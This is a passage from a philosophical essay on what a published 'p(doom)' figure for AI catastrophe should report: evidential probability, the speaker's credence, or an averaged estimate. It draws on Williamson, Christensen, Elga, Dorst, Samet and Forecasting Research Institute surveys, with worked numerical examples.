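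Williamson shows that you can know something even when the probability that you know it is as low as you like. If you can read a finely divided clock to within *m* positions either way, the probability that you know what you in fact know about the hand's position is 1/(2*m* + 1), which is 1/21 for a margin of ten positions.

The speaker might instead report the expected evidential probability, but they can't know what that is either, because it depends on the result. If the result is 3, the candidates are 2%, 10% and 30%, which average 14%. If the result is 2, the average is (1 + 2 + 10)/3, or about 4.3%, and if the result is 4, it is (10 + 30 + 43)/3, or about 27.7%. The speaker can be sure that 14% is not the evidential probability itself, because no result makes it 14%. An average need not equal any of the possible values, but a reader could easily mistake 14% for the evidential probability.

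Suppose another rule tells the speaker what to report at each result, and the speaker can always tell what it requires. It must require the same number at results 1 and 2, because at result 1 the speaker can't tell them apart. The same reasoning applies to results 2 and 3, and so on up to 5, so the rule must require the same number at every result and ignore the glimpse. One such rule is "Always say 18.4%". That number is the average of all five risks, and therefore the probability of doom before anyone looked at the chart. Williamson's *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized* (2008) argues more generally that the only rules we can always know whether we are following are trivial.

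### What an exactly true report gives away

Suppose someone who knows the whole set-up, but hasn't seen the chart, learns from a reliable source that the speaker's evidence supports doom to exactly 10%. Only result 3 gives 10%, so the result must be 3. The probability of doom given result 3 is 4%, so this person should now be 4% confident of doom. If they adopted the 10%, they would be more than twice as confident as they should be, even though the report is true.

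The speaker should make the same adjustment on hearing the report. Their 10% was reasonable only while the result might have been 4, because that possibility contributes 25 of the 30 points in the sum. Once they learn that 10% was right, they know the result isn't 4.

An exact report can also raise confidence. Someone who learns that the evidence supports exactly 43% should infer result 5 and move to 61%. "The evidence supports at least 10%" leaves open results 3, 4 and 5, so someone who hadn't seen the chart should become (4 + 25 + 61)/3 = 30% confident of doom. When the evidence supports exactly 10%, the exact figure and this lower bound are both true, but the exact figure should lead the listener to 4% and the lower bound to 30%.

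Christensen (2010) describes a similar case in *Rational Reflection*. Chloe is looking at an unmarked clock whose minute hand is at 21 minutes past. It's rational for her to be 30% confident that the hand is at 21, and less confident in each neighbouring position. Then somebody gives her a chart of what it would be rational to believe at every position of the hand. According to the chart, 30% is the rational confidence in "21" only if the hand is at 21. So if she learned that 30% was rational, she should become certain that the hand is at 21.

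In *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, Elga (2013) explains why you shouldn't simply copy the right opinion once you learn that it's right. He compares the opinions that might be rational to a panel of supposed experts, only one of whom is genuine. The genuine expert may not know that they are genuine. If you do know, you have information the expert lacks, and your opinion should take it into account.

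### What drives the gap

If the chart had labels, the speaker would know that the result was 3, and a rational speaker's reports would all be 4%.

Uncertainty about the result isn't enough to make the reports differ. Suppose the company prints a large "3" and warns that the true result is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4. The speaker knows no more about the true result than they did after the glimpse, and the evidential probability of doom is again 10%. But this time they know that their evidence is the printed figure and the warning, so they can calculate 10% and know that it's right. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that Williamson's argument requires non-standard assumptions about what looks like ordinary observational error. The printed figure partly supports this objection, because it shows that an ordinary measurement with a known error produces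 no gap between the reports. The gap appears when the true result also affects how much the speaker knows.

That can happen even if the speaker knows exactly how the chart looks to them. In a richer version of the clock, Williamson distinguishes the hand's real position from its apparent one, and supposes that people know less when the two don't match. You know the real position to within your usual margin of the apparent one, plus the size of any error in the appearance. In the chart's case, the bar looks like a 3 to the speaker, and they know that it does. If the result really is 3, they know that it's between 2 and 4, and the evidential probability is 10%. If it is really 2 or 4, they know only that it's within two steps of 3, which rules out nothing, so the evidential probability is 18.4%. When the result is 3, the candidates are therefore 18.4%, 10% and 18.4%, with an average of 15.6%.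 A critic who thinks that evidence consists only of how things look will reject this version, because on that view the speaker's evidence is the same whatever the real result.

The size of the gap also depends on how the risks rise. If they instead rise in equal steps (2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%), the evidential probabilities at results 2, 3 and 4 are 6%, 10% and 14%. At result 3 the average of these three is 10%, the same as the evidential probability. Somebody who learned that the evidence supported exactly 10% would infer result 3 and stay at 10%. The speaker still can't tell which of the three candidates is right, but the best estimate happens to be correct.

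This agreement depends on the result being in the middle. At result 1 of the equal-steps version, the evidential probability is (2 + 6)/2 = 4%, while the expected value is (4 + 6)/2 = 5%. *Why Williamson’s Account of Anti-Luminosity Has Important Implications For Educational Assessment* describes a similar example from a 2012 lecture by Williamson, with five moments in time instead of five results. The average matches the true value at the fourth moment, but it cannot match where a quantity is at its highest or lowest, because all the uncertainty there lies on one side.

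At result 3 in the original version, one candidate is 8 points below 10% and another is 20 points above it, so the average exceeds 10% by (20 − 8)/3 = 4 points. Christensen makes the same point about a pilot who is nearly certain of having enough fuel, and then learns that lack of oxygen may have impaired their reasoning. The right confidence can't be much higher than the pilot's, but it could be far lower, so the size of the possible error matters as well as its direction. The imbalance goes the other way at result 4 of the chart, where the evidential probability is 30% and the average is 27.7%, so averaging doesn't always make a speaker more pessimistic.

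### What is artificial in the model

No real speaker has a table giving the probability of doom for each possible test result. The inference from 10% to 4% depends on such a table, so nobody who reads a p(doom) in a newspaper can make that inference. Real evidence also doesn't come as a single number with five equally likely values.

Some of the other simplifications matter less. Williamson argues that his main result still holds if the prior is slightly uneven, if the positions form a continuous line, or if they vary in several dimensions. Christensen points out that equal thirds are unrealistic, since a glimpse normally favours positions near the true one. Suppose instead that the speaker's evidence gives probability 1/2 to the true result and 1/4 to each neighbour. The evidential probability at result 3 is then (1 + 2 × 4 + 25)/4 = 8.5%. The same calculation gives 1.75% at result 2 and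 28.75% at result 4. The expected value at result 3 is (1.75 + 2 × 8.5 + 28.75)/4, or about 11.9%, which is still about 3.4 points above the evidential probability there.

The fixed margin of one step is harder to defend. People don't normally know exactly how precise their own knowledge is, and a speaker unsure of this would have even more candidates. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that Williamson's case for margins of error fails when the quantity is the same in all similar situations. The height of a bar on a printed chart may be such a quantity, since it couldn't easily have been different. The margin is only an assumption of the model, but anyone who applied the model to a real chart would have to answer her objection.

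Dorst's objection in *Evidence* (2016) is more fundamental. He argues that the unmarked clock is paradoxical as described, and his principle of Trust rules it out. Trust also rules out the speaker at result 3, who is certain that the result is between 2 and 4 even though the evidence makes this certainty probably unwarranted. If he is right, evidence can't have this structure.

The two main effects don't depend on that structure, because they also occur in an example that Dorst uses. Good arguments tend to spread because they are good, and bad ones because they seem good, so the bad arguments you meet are hard to recognise. Dorst supposes that you should be 80% confident that an argument is good if it is good, and 40% confident if it is bad. If the argument is good, the expected value of the right confidence is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%, which is 8 points below the right confidence of 80%.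 If you then learned that 80% was the right confidence, you could infer that the argument was good and become certain of it.

In another of Dorst's examples, evidence and truth don't correspond exactly. Three engineers share complicated evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois is 50% confident that it is, and Hiedi is 90% confident. Mil leans towards Lois's side, but she respects Hiedi's expertise and settles on 70%. Then an expert tells her that the evidence supported 70%. Dorst points out that she has now learned that Hiedi misjudged the evidence, which removes her reason for going as high as 70%. In his version of the case, she should drop to 60%.

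## Should the number be the speaker's credence?

A speaker who can't tell how strongly their evidence supports doom still has some credence in it and could publish that number. People who ask "What's your p(doom)?" seem to want it. The answer is sincere if it matches the speaker's credence, so a speaker who is 20% confident and says 20% isn't lying, even if the evidence supports only 5%.

### What credences are good for

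People act on their credences. Suppose a woman of 35 can spend $1,000 now or save it for retirement, when it would be worth 1.5 times as much to her, or nothing if doom comes first. If her credence in doom before retirement is *c*, saving is worth 1.5 × (1 − *c*) times as much as spending, so she should save if *c* is below 1/3. If her evidence supports 40% but her credence is only 10%, she will save, so anyone trying to predict her choice needs to know her credence.

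On many questions, we can also score credences against what happens. A common method, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and gives the forecaster a penalty equal to the squared distance between that number and the forecast. If you are 10% confident of something and report *r*, the penalty you should expect is

$$0.1\,(1-r)^2+0.9\,r^2$$

The Brier score penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if doom happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster whose credence in doom is 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 if she reports 10%, 0.13 if she reports 30%, and 0.10 if she reports zero. She therefore expects the lowest penalty when she reports her actual credence.

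In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected thousands of forecasts from 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has since published the first accuracy results. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, so their penalties were 0.95 and 0.84 respectively, out of a possible 1.

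Nobody will be able to score a p(doom) after an extinction. A good record on other questions is some reason to trust a forecaster about doom, but perhaps not much. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, described a project with 22 participants in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Some participants put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and others put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and said how far various events before 2030 would change their minds. They expected the most informative of these questions to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. So by their own account, the questions that anyone can score soon have little bearing on doom.

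### Why bets don't reveal a credence in doom

The traditional way to measure a credence is to see how someone bets. In the version Moon and Jackson describe in *Credence*, if you will pay *n* dollars for a ticket that pays *m* dollars if an event happens and nothing otherwise, your credence that it will happen is roughly *n*/*m*.

Nobody should pay for a ticket that pays out on human extinction, because nobody would be around to collect. Even someone 90% confident of extinction would offer nothing, so a betting test would put their credence at zero. A ticket on survival doesn't work either. Suppose it pays $100 in 2050 and the buyer owes nothing until then. If humanity has died out by then, the buyer never has to pay, so even a pessimist should agree to any price below $100.

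A loan partly avoids the problem. An optimist gives a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum on an agreed date if humanity still exists. A pessimist with credence *c* who values money equally now and later should agree to repay up to 100/(1 − *c*) dollars, which is $111 at 10% and $125 at 20%. But ten years of interest at 3% would alone turn $100 into $134, so small differences in how much the two people value money now, or in how far the lender trusts the borrower, could easily hide the difference between 10% and 20%. For doom by 2100, many lenders and borrowers would die of old age before the loan was due.

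Other behaviour doesn't reveal a credence any more precisely. The woman's pension shows at most that her credence is below 1/3, and only to someone who knows how much she values the money. Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, argues that even if we knew all of someone's preferences and values, we could tell only which things they find more likely than others, not how much more likely. So we mostly have to rely on what speakers tell us.

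### Amy's package

Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that a credence is a belief about evidential probability. If they are right, speakers may not have to choose between reporting their credence and reporting the evidential probability. An example from the philosopher Jason Konek counts against their view. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) calls the reasoning behind the example the inscrutable evidence argument and fills in the details.

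Amy is waiting for a package. She knows that it has arrived if and only if a certain prime number, 2⁸²⁵⁸⁹⁹³³ − 1, ends in 1 or 3. She also knows that a prime this large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. She hasn't worked out which, so she is 50% confident that the package has arrived. But the last digit is a matter of arithmetic, so her evidence already settles the question, and a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would be certain of the answer. Amy knows this, so she believes that the evidential probability is either 0 or 100%, but she can't tell which.

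Amy could in fact have solved this on paper. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6. Since 82,589,933 is one more than a multiple of 4, that power of 2 ends in 2, and the prime ends in 1. The package has arrived, and the evidential probability was 100% all along. Until she notices the pattern, though, her 50% seems perfectly reasonable. It makes sense for her to take a bet at even odds, or to ask a neighbour to check the porch. (Her 50% is also the average of her two candidates, and some philosophers think a rational credence always equals that average.)

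Doom could be partly like this. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. For a perfect reasoner, the experiments and mathematics that we already have might settle whether anyone can align a superintelligent system with the available methods. Suppose a speaker believes this, and thinks it 30% likely that the answer is no. They would put doom at 90% if the answer is no and at 2% if it is yes. Their credence should then be

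$$0.3\times 90\%+0.7\times 2\%=28.4\%$$

A speaker might have a 28% credence in doom but be sure that a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would say either 90% or 2%. This speaker should publish 28% if p(doom) means credence, and 2% if it means the most probable value of the evidential probability.

Amy knows exactly what her evidence is, so the argument doesn't depend on Williamson's claims about luminosity. She is unsure what follows from that evidence. It is hard to say how much of the uncertainty about doom is of this kind. Present evidence surely doesn't determine what governments will do in the 2040s, and it may not determine whether alignment is feasible.

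### Three replies to the argument

Moon and Jackson start with an easier case. Fred is 50% confident of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, even though he knows that its objective probability is either 0 or 1. Moon and Jackson say these don't conflict, because his 50% is a belief about how likely the conjecture is given his evidence.

In their harder case, a trustworthy genie tells Sally that her complicated evidence either strongly supports some claim or strongly counts against it. Moon and Jackson reply that Sally's total evidence also includes the fact that she can't tell which. That total evidence supports the claim to about 50%, which is how confident she is in it.

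The reply is convincing for Sally, but it fails for Amy if evidential probability follows the usual rules. If *E* implies that the package has arrived, *P(h|E)* is 1, and adding facts about Amy's difficulties with arithmetic to *E* doesn't change that. Moon and Jackson have a less strict kind of probability in mind. They think that someone who hasn't yet multiplied 567 by 123 can truly say that the answer is very unlikely to be 69,741, even though it is. This is a normal way to use "unlikely". But if p(doom) is used this way, two people with the same evidence and standards could correctly give different numbers because one of them had thought for longer.

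Buchanan and Dogramaci endorse Moon and Jackson's reply and add an example. A meteorologist knows that the data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but also knows that a drug has impaired their ability to read the data, and settles on 50%. Buchanan and Dogramaci distinguish the meteorologist's belief about the probability of rain *given the data* from their belief about the probability of rain. Only the second is a credence. Its truth depends on evidence, but it isn't about evidence. Similarly, the truth of a child's belief that it is noon depends on a time zone, but the belief isn't about time zones.

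If Buchanan and Dogramaci are right, a credence is a belief about evidential probability, but it can still rationally differ from your best estimate of what your evidence supports when you can't tell what your evidence is. For example, the speaker who glimpsed result 3 on the unlabelled chart could rightly be 10% confident of doom and also think it 2/3 likely that their evidence supports some other number.

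Lennertz develops an idea that Moon and Jackson mention in passing, that Amy *accepts* 50% without believing it. To accept something is to rely on it for some purpose without being committed to its truth. You might accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land, while believing that Einstein's theory is the true one. Lennertz also describes Zelda, who calculates a restaurant tip by her own elaborate rules and keeps getting either $45 or $55. Her parking is about to run out, so she accepts $50, though she knows it is wrong, and tells each of the five diners to add $10.

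Lennertz thinks the argument fails whether or not accepting a probability counts as having a credence. If it does, Amy's acceptance of 50% is her credence. If it doesn't, she has no 50% credence and only behaves as if she had one. Lennertz leans towards the second view, because acceptance may not have to obey the laws of probability as strictly as belief does. If Amy accepted both 45% and 55%, she would still have the same reason to ask her neighbour, although using one figure or the other would put her on opposite sides of a bet at even odds.

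Acceptance seems to describe some p(doom)s well. Someone torn between 2% and 90% may settle on 28% because they need a number to plan around. But which number it makes sense to accept depends on the purpose. The same person might assume 50% when designing safeguards and ignore doom when choosing a mortgage, so readers learn little from an accepted number unless they also know what the speaker uses it for.

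### What "doom is 10% likely" asserts

Speakers usually say "doom is 10% likely" rather than "my credence in doom is 10%", and philosophers of language disagree about what the first kind of sentence does.

According to Seth Yalcin's *credal expressivism*, which Dogramaci explains and draws on, a probability statement expresses the speaker's confidence without describing it. "Birds fly" expresses a belief of mine, but it is a remark about birds. Similarly, "Ed is probably late" expresses high confidence that Ed is late, but it isn't a remark about the speaker's mind. On this view, speakers are sincere as long as they have the credence they express. Amy can say "50%" without hesitation, and Huang's zero is sincere if he has no doubt at all that AI won't end the world by 2030.

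Contextualists think the sentence is about how strongly some body of evidence supports doom, and that the context determines which body of evidence. Sincere speakers must believe what they say, so Amy can't sincerely say "50%" if the sentence is about what her own evidence supports in the strict sense.

Contextualists have difficulty explaining some disagreements. In Lennertz's example, one person is 75% confident of rain and another is 25% confident. They seem to disagree, but if each is talking about their own evidence, both can be right. Huang and Hubinger likewise seem to disagree about doom.

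It can also be hard to say whose evidence matters. Moon and Jackson imagine a spy who overhears someone say "There is probably no spy here." The spy can correctly call this false, even though the speaker's evidence supports it. Speakers can avoid much of this trouble by naming the evidence they are using. For example, an Anthropic employee could say whether their 10% is based on public information or on results the company has redacted.

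Buchanan and Dogramaci suggest that whoever assesses a probability claim should use their own present evidence. On this view, someone whose evidence supports 30% should call another person's "10%" false, even if 10% was exactly the right response to the evidence that person had. They should treat their own past claims the same way. Huang and Hubinger then really disagree, since no single body of evidence supports both zero and more than 10%. The drawback is that speakers may have to call their own p(doom) false a year after publishing it, even if it was sincere and well supported at the time.

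Sarah Moss argues that what people believe can be probabilistic. On her view, the content of the belief that doom is 10% likely is the set of probability distributions that give doom 10%, rather than an ordinary proposition about evidence. To support this, she imagines two demigods who believe all the same propositions and agree on what their evidence supports, but differ over how likely it is to rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that this begs the question, because in their view one demigod believes the proposition that rain is likely and the other doesn't.

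Moss also argues that such beliefs can be knowledge. You can know that a fair coin is 50% likely to land heads. But to know something, you must hold a belief that could not easily have been wrong, and Leike said that his p(doom) would depend largely on his mood. If someone's 10% could easily have been 25% in a worse mood, they don't know that doom is 10% likely, even if it is. They may still know that it is more than 1% likely. If people should assert only what they know, as some philosophers think, then a sincere speaker with a 10% credence may still be wrong to say "10%".

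### Do speakers know their own credences?

A sincere p(doom) may accurately report how confident the speaker is and still be badly wrong about doom. People can become more confident of doom just because all their friends are worried. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares people in Silicon Valley trading these numbers to people trading baseball cards. If the evidence didn't produce the speaker's confidence, other people can't learn much about AI from the number.

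The number may not match the speaker's credence. Karger recalls a podcast in which a *New York Times* journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom). In Karger's paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk. Asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. That is in the middle of the 10–20% range that Hinton gives as a warning. Either Khan was much more worried than she sounded, or 15% didn't reflect how likely she thought doom was.

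Dogramaci says that for most matters outside a casino "no one can honestly report exact numbers" for their degrees of belief. People can say that their confidence is fairly low, very high, or about fifty-fifty. They can't get an exact number simply by measuring a feeling, because people often feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out in the 1920s.

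One popular theory of how people know what they believe, which Dogramaci extends to degrees of belief, starts from an observation by Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the world, not about your own mind. If you conclude that there probably will be one, you can infer that you are fairly confident of it. If people find their p(doom) this way, they get it by thinking about AI, which is also how they would estimate the probability their evidence supports. This may be why so few speakers say whether they are reporting that estimate or their own confidence.

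Other philosophers think that people can be quite wrong about their own credences. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* (Roush 2016) follows Ramsey in treating a credence as a disposition to act. People who sincerely deny any racial prejudice may still prefer one of two otherwise identical CVs because of the name at the top. Roush concludes that they are wrong about what they believe. Likewise, a researcher might say that the probability of doom is 30% but act, in every decision that doom would affect, like someone who thought it was 1%.

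A speaker can publish "10%" without being 10% confident, for example because of a slip in arithmetic. Some philosophers reply to Roush that a person who has just announced their odds must know what they are, but having odds is different from announcing them. Roush also argues that even a gross mistake about your own credences needn't be irrational, in the sense of exposing you to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Checking whether a speaker's numbers are consistent therefore won't reveal the mistake.

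Williamson's argument about feeling cold also applies here. Suppose a researcher's credence in doom rises gradually from 5% to 30% over three years. At some point it passes 15%, and just afterwards she isn't yet in a position to know that it has. A defender of luminosity could say that having a credence partly consists in being disposed to believe that you have it. Dogramaci mentions a theory of this kind, and it may well be true of rough levels of confidence, but it is harder to believe for differences as small as that between 14% and 16%.

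An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that errors in a p(doom) can be enormous, well beyond the point or two that would hardly matter to readers.

### An experiment with two answer formats

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. They gave the probability of various disasters as percentages. Their median answer for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

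The Institute then went back to participants from the same group and changed two things. It showed them the probabilities of about ten other events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It also asked them to fill in the *X* in "1 in *X*" instead of giving a percentage. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

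In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. The participants had learned nothing new about AI between the two answers. If both answers reported credences, a list of unrelated events and a new answer box changed those credences by a factor of hundreds of thousands. More plausibly, most participants only thought that extinction was very unlikely, and the form of the question determined what number they gave.

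Because the format and the examples changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. In a follow-up, the Institute removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Rodriguez and Harris report Karger's suggestion that these people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answer isn't a credence in the usual sense, since they would have picked a smaller number if the list had contained one.

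The lower figure may deserve some weight, and the higher one may not be an illusion. Examples can improve an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger could check that guess against death records, but nobody has such records for extinction by AI.

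As of Karger's interview in September 2024, the Institute hadn't repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. People who have argued about AI risk for years probably have more settled opinions, and those who work with probabilities should be less easily swayed by the format. But the effect could be much smaller than 600,000-fold and still matter. A tenfold effect among experts would turn a p(doom) of 3% into 0.3%. Speakers who want to report their credence could at least answer in both formats and see whether they get the same number.

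### Hinton's two numbers

Axios gives Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, without the figure above 50% that he said he actually believed before allowing for other people's opinions. Forecasters often call an estimate made before that adjustment an *independent impression* and one made after it an *all-things-considered view*.

The two figures don't contradict each other if they concern different evidence. Hinton can consistently think that *P*(*h*|*E*₁) is above 50% and *P*(*h*|*E*₂) is 10–20%, where *E*₁ is his evidence without other people's opinions and *E*₂ is all his evidence.

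Suppose Hinton's first figure is 60% and his colleagues' opinions lower it to 15%. The odds of doom then fall from 1.5 (60 to 40) to about 0.18 (15 to 85), a factor of 8.5. For Bayes' rule to justify that drop, his colleagues would have to be 8.5 times as likely to hold their opinions if doom isn't coming as if it is. That is a lot of weight to give colleagues who, like him, have never seen a superintelligent system. He may instead have taken a rough average. If the others average 5%, he gets 15% by giving his own impression a weight of 2/11 and theirs 9/11.

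Either number could be his credence, given what he said. If he has really deferred to the others, his credence is 10–20%, and the higher figure is only what he would think if he had nobody else's opinion to consider. But he said that he *actually* thought the risk was above 50%, so perhaps that is still his credence, and 10–20% is a figure he accepts, in Lennertz's sense, for public discussion. He may not know himself which is right.

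Readers who combine several p(doom)s need to know whether each one is an independent impression or already reflects other people's views. Suppose three researchers have independent impressions of 60%, 5% and 5%. If each gives equal weight to all three impressions, they all publish 23%. A reader would see three experts in complete agreement and not know that one of them, going by the arguments alone, finds doom more likely than not.

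## Should the number be the expected evidential probability?

A speaker who can't tell which of several probabilities the evidence supports could publish the expected evidential probability, which is the average of the candidates weighted by how probable each one is. This number doesn't depend on the speaker's mood. The speaker torn between 5% and 40% would publish 19%, and the speaker who glimpsed result 3 on the unlabelled chart would publish 14%.

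People often estimate unknown quantities like this. In *Quantified Beliefs and Believed Quantities*, Samet (2000) gives the example of John, who doesn't know his neighbour's age and says "about seventy five". How strongly the evidence supports doom is also an unknown quantity, so it seems sensible to estimate it the same way.

Christensen compares two people who are each 70% confident that the next US president will be a Democrat. Ava doubts that her evidence supports exactly 70%, but she has no reason to think that number too high rather than too low, so she can stay at 70%. Brayden, a staunch Republican, finds good psychological evidence that he almost always overestimates the probability of unpleasant outcomes and never underestimates it, so he should become less confident. Averaging explains the difference, because the probabilities that Ava's evidence might support average 70%, while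 Brayden's average less. Anyone who finds AI frightening and publishes a p(doom) might wonder whether they have overestimated it in the same way.

### Rational Reflection

Christensen also imagines a bettor who has studied a lot of racing data and is 40% confident that a horse will finish in the money. An oracle who is never wrong about evidence then tells the bettor that the data support 70%. The bettor should clearly move to about 70%. If the oracle says only that the data support a figure between 60% and 80%, the bettor should end up in that range.

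A principle called *Rational Reflection* generalizes this. Write *P*(*q*) for the evidential probability of a proposition *q* on the speaker's evidence, whatever that probability is. The principle is

$$P\big(q\mid P(q)=t\big)=t$$

In words, if you learn that your evidence supports *q* to degree *t*, you should be confident of *q* to degree *t*. The averaging rule follows in two steps:

$$P(q)=\sum_t P\big(P(q)=t\big)\,P\big(q\mid P(q)=t\big)=\sum_t P\big(P(q)=t\big)\,t$$

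The first step uses the law of total probability to group the possibilities by how strongly the evidence supports *q*, then add up the share of each group in which *q* is true. The second step uses Rational Reflection to replace the conditional probability of *q* in each group with *t*, the evidential probability of *q* in that group. The result is the expected evidential probability of *q*. So if Rational Reflection is true, the evidential probability of doom always equals its expected value, and a speaker who publishes that expected value publishes the probability the evidence supports.

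Few philosophers have committed to this. Christensen states the principle and thinks it fits the cases of the bettor and the pilot, but writes that he "would certainly not claim" that it is correct. Dorst lists Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz, and Richard Pettigrew and Michael Titelbaum, among those who discuss averaging rules. He thinks both pairs seem to have presupposed that such a rule is compatible with higher-order uncertainty, which is weaker than saying they endorse it.

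### Samet's theorem

The averaging rule isn't compatible with higher-order uncertainty. Samet studied an agent whose estimate of every quantity equals the agent's estimate of that estimate. If John estimates his neighbour's age at 75, he must also estimate his own estimate at 75. Samet proved that this condition is equivalent to the averaging rule and to a version of Rational Reflection. He also proved that an agent who satisfies it is always certain of being *introspective*, which means being certain of one's own probabilities.

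An agent can be certain of this and wrong. Suppose a ball is red, green or blue. If it's red or green, the agent is certain of the right colour. If it's blue, the agent gives red and green a probability of 50% each. This obeys the averaging rule, because 50% is the average of the probabilities that the agent gives to red when the ball is red (100%) and when it's green (zero). But when the ball is blue, the agent is sure of having no doubt about the colour, and is wrong. The agent also gives the truth, blue, a probability of zero. If we exclude such cases, the result is much stronger:

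*If the evidential probability of every proposition equals its own expected value, and the actual state never has an evidential probability of zero, there is no higher-order uncertainty.*

According to E=K, evidence is always true, so it never rules out the actual state. The extra condition therefore holds as long as the prior gives every state a nonzero probability.

A short proof works for any model with finitely many states. For any proposition *q*, let *M* be the highest evidential probability that *q* has in any state, and let *A* be the proposition that the evidential probability of *q* is *M*.

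1. Suppose *A* is true. The evidential probability of *q* is then *M*. By the averaging rule, it is also an average of candidates, none of which is above *M*. An average can be that high only if all the candidates are equal to *M*. The evidence therefore makes *A* certain.
2. Suppose *A* is false. Apply the averaging rule to *A* itself. In every state where *A* is true, its evidential probability is 1 (by step 1), so those states alone contribute *P*(*A*) to the average. But the whole average is *P*(*A*), so the states where *A* is false must contribute nothing. The actual state is one of them, and its weight is above zero, so *A* must have an evidential probability of zero there.

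So the evidence always settles whether *A* is true. We can then set aside the states where *A* is true and repeat the argument with the next highest value of *P*(*q*), until no states are left. The evidence therefore always makes it certain how strongly it supports *q*. Since *q* could be any proposition, there is no higher-order uncertainty.

Elga gives an even shorter proof against a version of Rational Reflection about whole probability functions. Suppose that a function *π* might be correct, meaning that it might be the one your evidence supports. The probability that *π* is correct, given that *π* is correct, is 1. Rational Reflection requires this to equal the probability that *π* assigns to its own correctness. So every function that might be correct must assign probability 1 to its own correctness.

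*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* argues that the clock examples fail against Rational Reflection because an ideal agent is subject only to random error. Even if that is right about clocks, these proofs don't depend on the clock or chart examples, so anyone who accepts the averaging rule for every proposition must still deny that it can ever be rational to doubt what one's evidence supports.

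### Why one match proves little

The averaging rule has to hold for every proposition, including propositions about the evidence. It can seem compatible with higher-order uncertainty if we check only one proposition. In Dorst's example, someone is 50% confident of something and thinks the right confidence is equally likely to be 40%, 50% or 60%. The average is 50%, as the rule requires.

In the version of the chart where the risks rise in equal steps, the rule gives the right probability of doom but the wrong probability for a proposition that the speaker needs in order to calculate it. At result 3, the candidate probabilities of doom are 6%, 10% and 14%, and they average 10%, which is what the evidence supports. The rule fails for the proposition that the result is 4. At result 3, the evidential probability of that proposition is 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if the result were 4, but zero if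 the result were 2. These three values average 2/9, not the 1/3 that the evidence supports.

Dorst's example of the good or bad argument makes the failure easier to see because it has only two possibilities. If the argument is good, you should be 80% confident that it's good, and the expected value of the right confidence is 72%. If it's bad, you should be 40% confident that it's good, and the expected value is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%. Averaging therefore makes your confidence too low when the argument is good and too high when it's bad. If you keep averaging the averages, your confidence approaches 67% in both cases, so it depends less and less on whether the argument is good.

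### Evidence, credence and publication

Samet's theorem rules out the claim that evidential probability always equals its own expected value. Someone could still propose that credences, or only published numbers, should equal the expected evidential probability.

For credences, the rule would be that your credence in any proposition should equal the average of its candidate evidential probabilities, weighted by your own credences in the candidates. In the model with five results, only one set of credences obeys this for every proposition: 2/13 for result 1, 3/13 each for results 2, 3 and 4, and 2/13 for result 5. The credence in doom is then

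$$\frac{2\times 1\%+3\times 1\%+3\times 4\%+3\times 25\%+2\times 61\%}{13}=\frac{214\%}{13}\approx 16.5\%$$

The speaker would have to hold these credences whatever the chart showed, so the glimpse would make no difference. If it showed result 3, they would also have to give a total credence of 4/13 to results 1 and 5, despite knowing that neither is the actual result.

A speaker could instead weight the candidates by their evidential probabilities and adopt the resulting 14% as a credence, but this has a milder form of the same defect. Averaging the three candidate functions gives the five results probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, so the speaker still places 2/9 of their confidence in results that their evidence excludes.

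The most cautious proposal is to publish 14% as an estimate of the evidential probability, without believing that doom is 14% likely. Samet's theorem doesn't rule this out, since nobody has to use an estimate as a credence. But the speaker can't tell whether the average is 4.3%, 14% or 27.7%, because that depends on the result. They could average again, over these three numbers, and get 15.3%, but they can't tell whether that is the right second average either.

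| Actual result | Evidential probability of doom | Averaged once | Averaged twice | Averaged three times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 8.3% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 14% | 15.3% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 30% | 27.7% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 43% | 36.5% | 32.1% | 29.1% | 16.5% |

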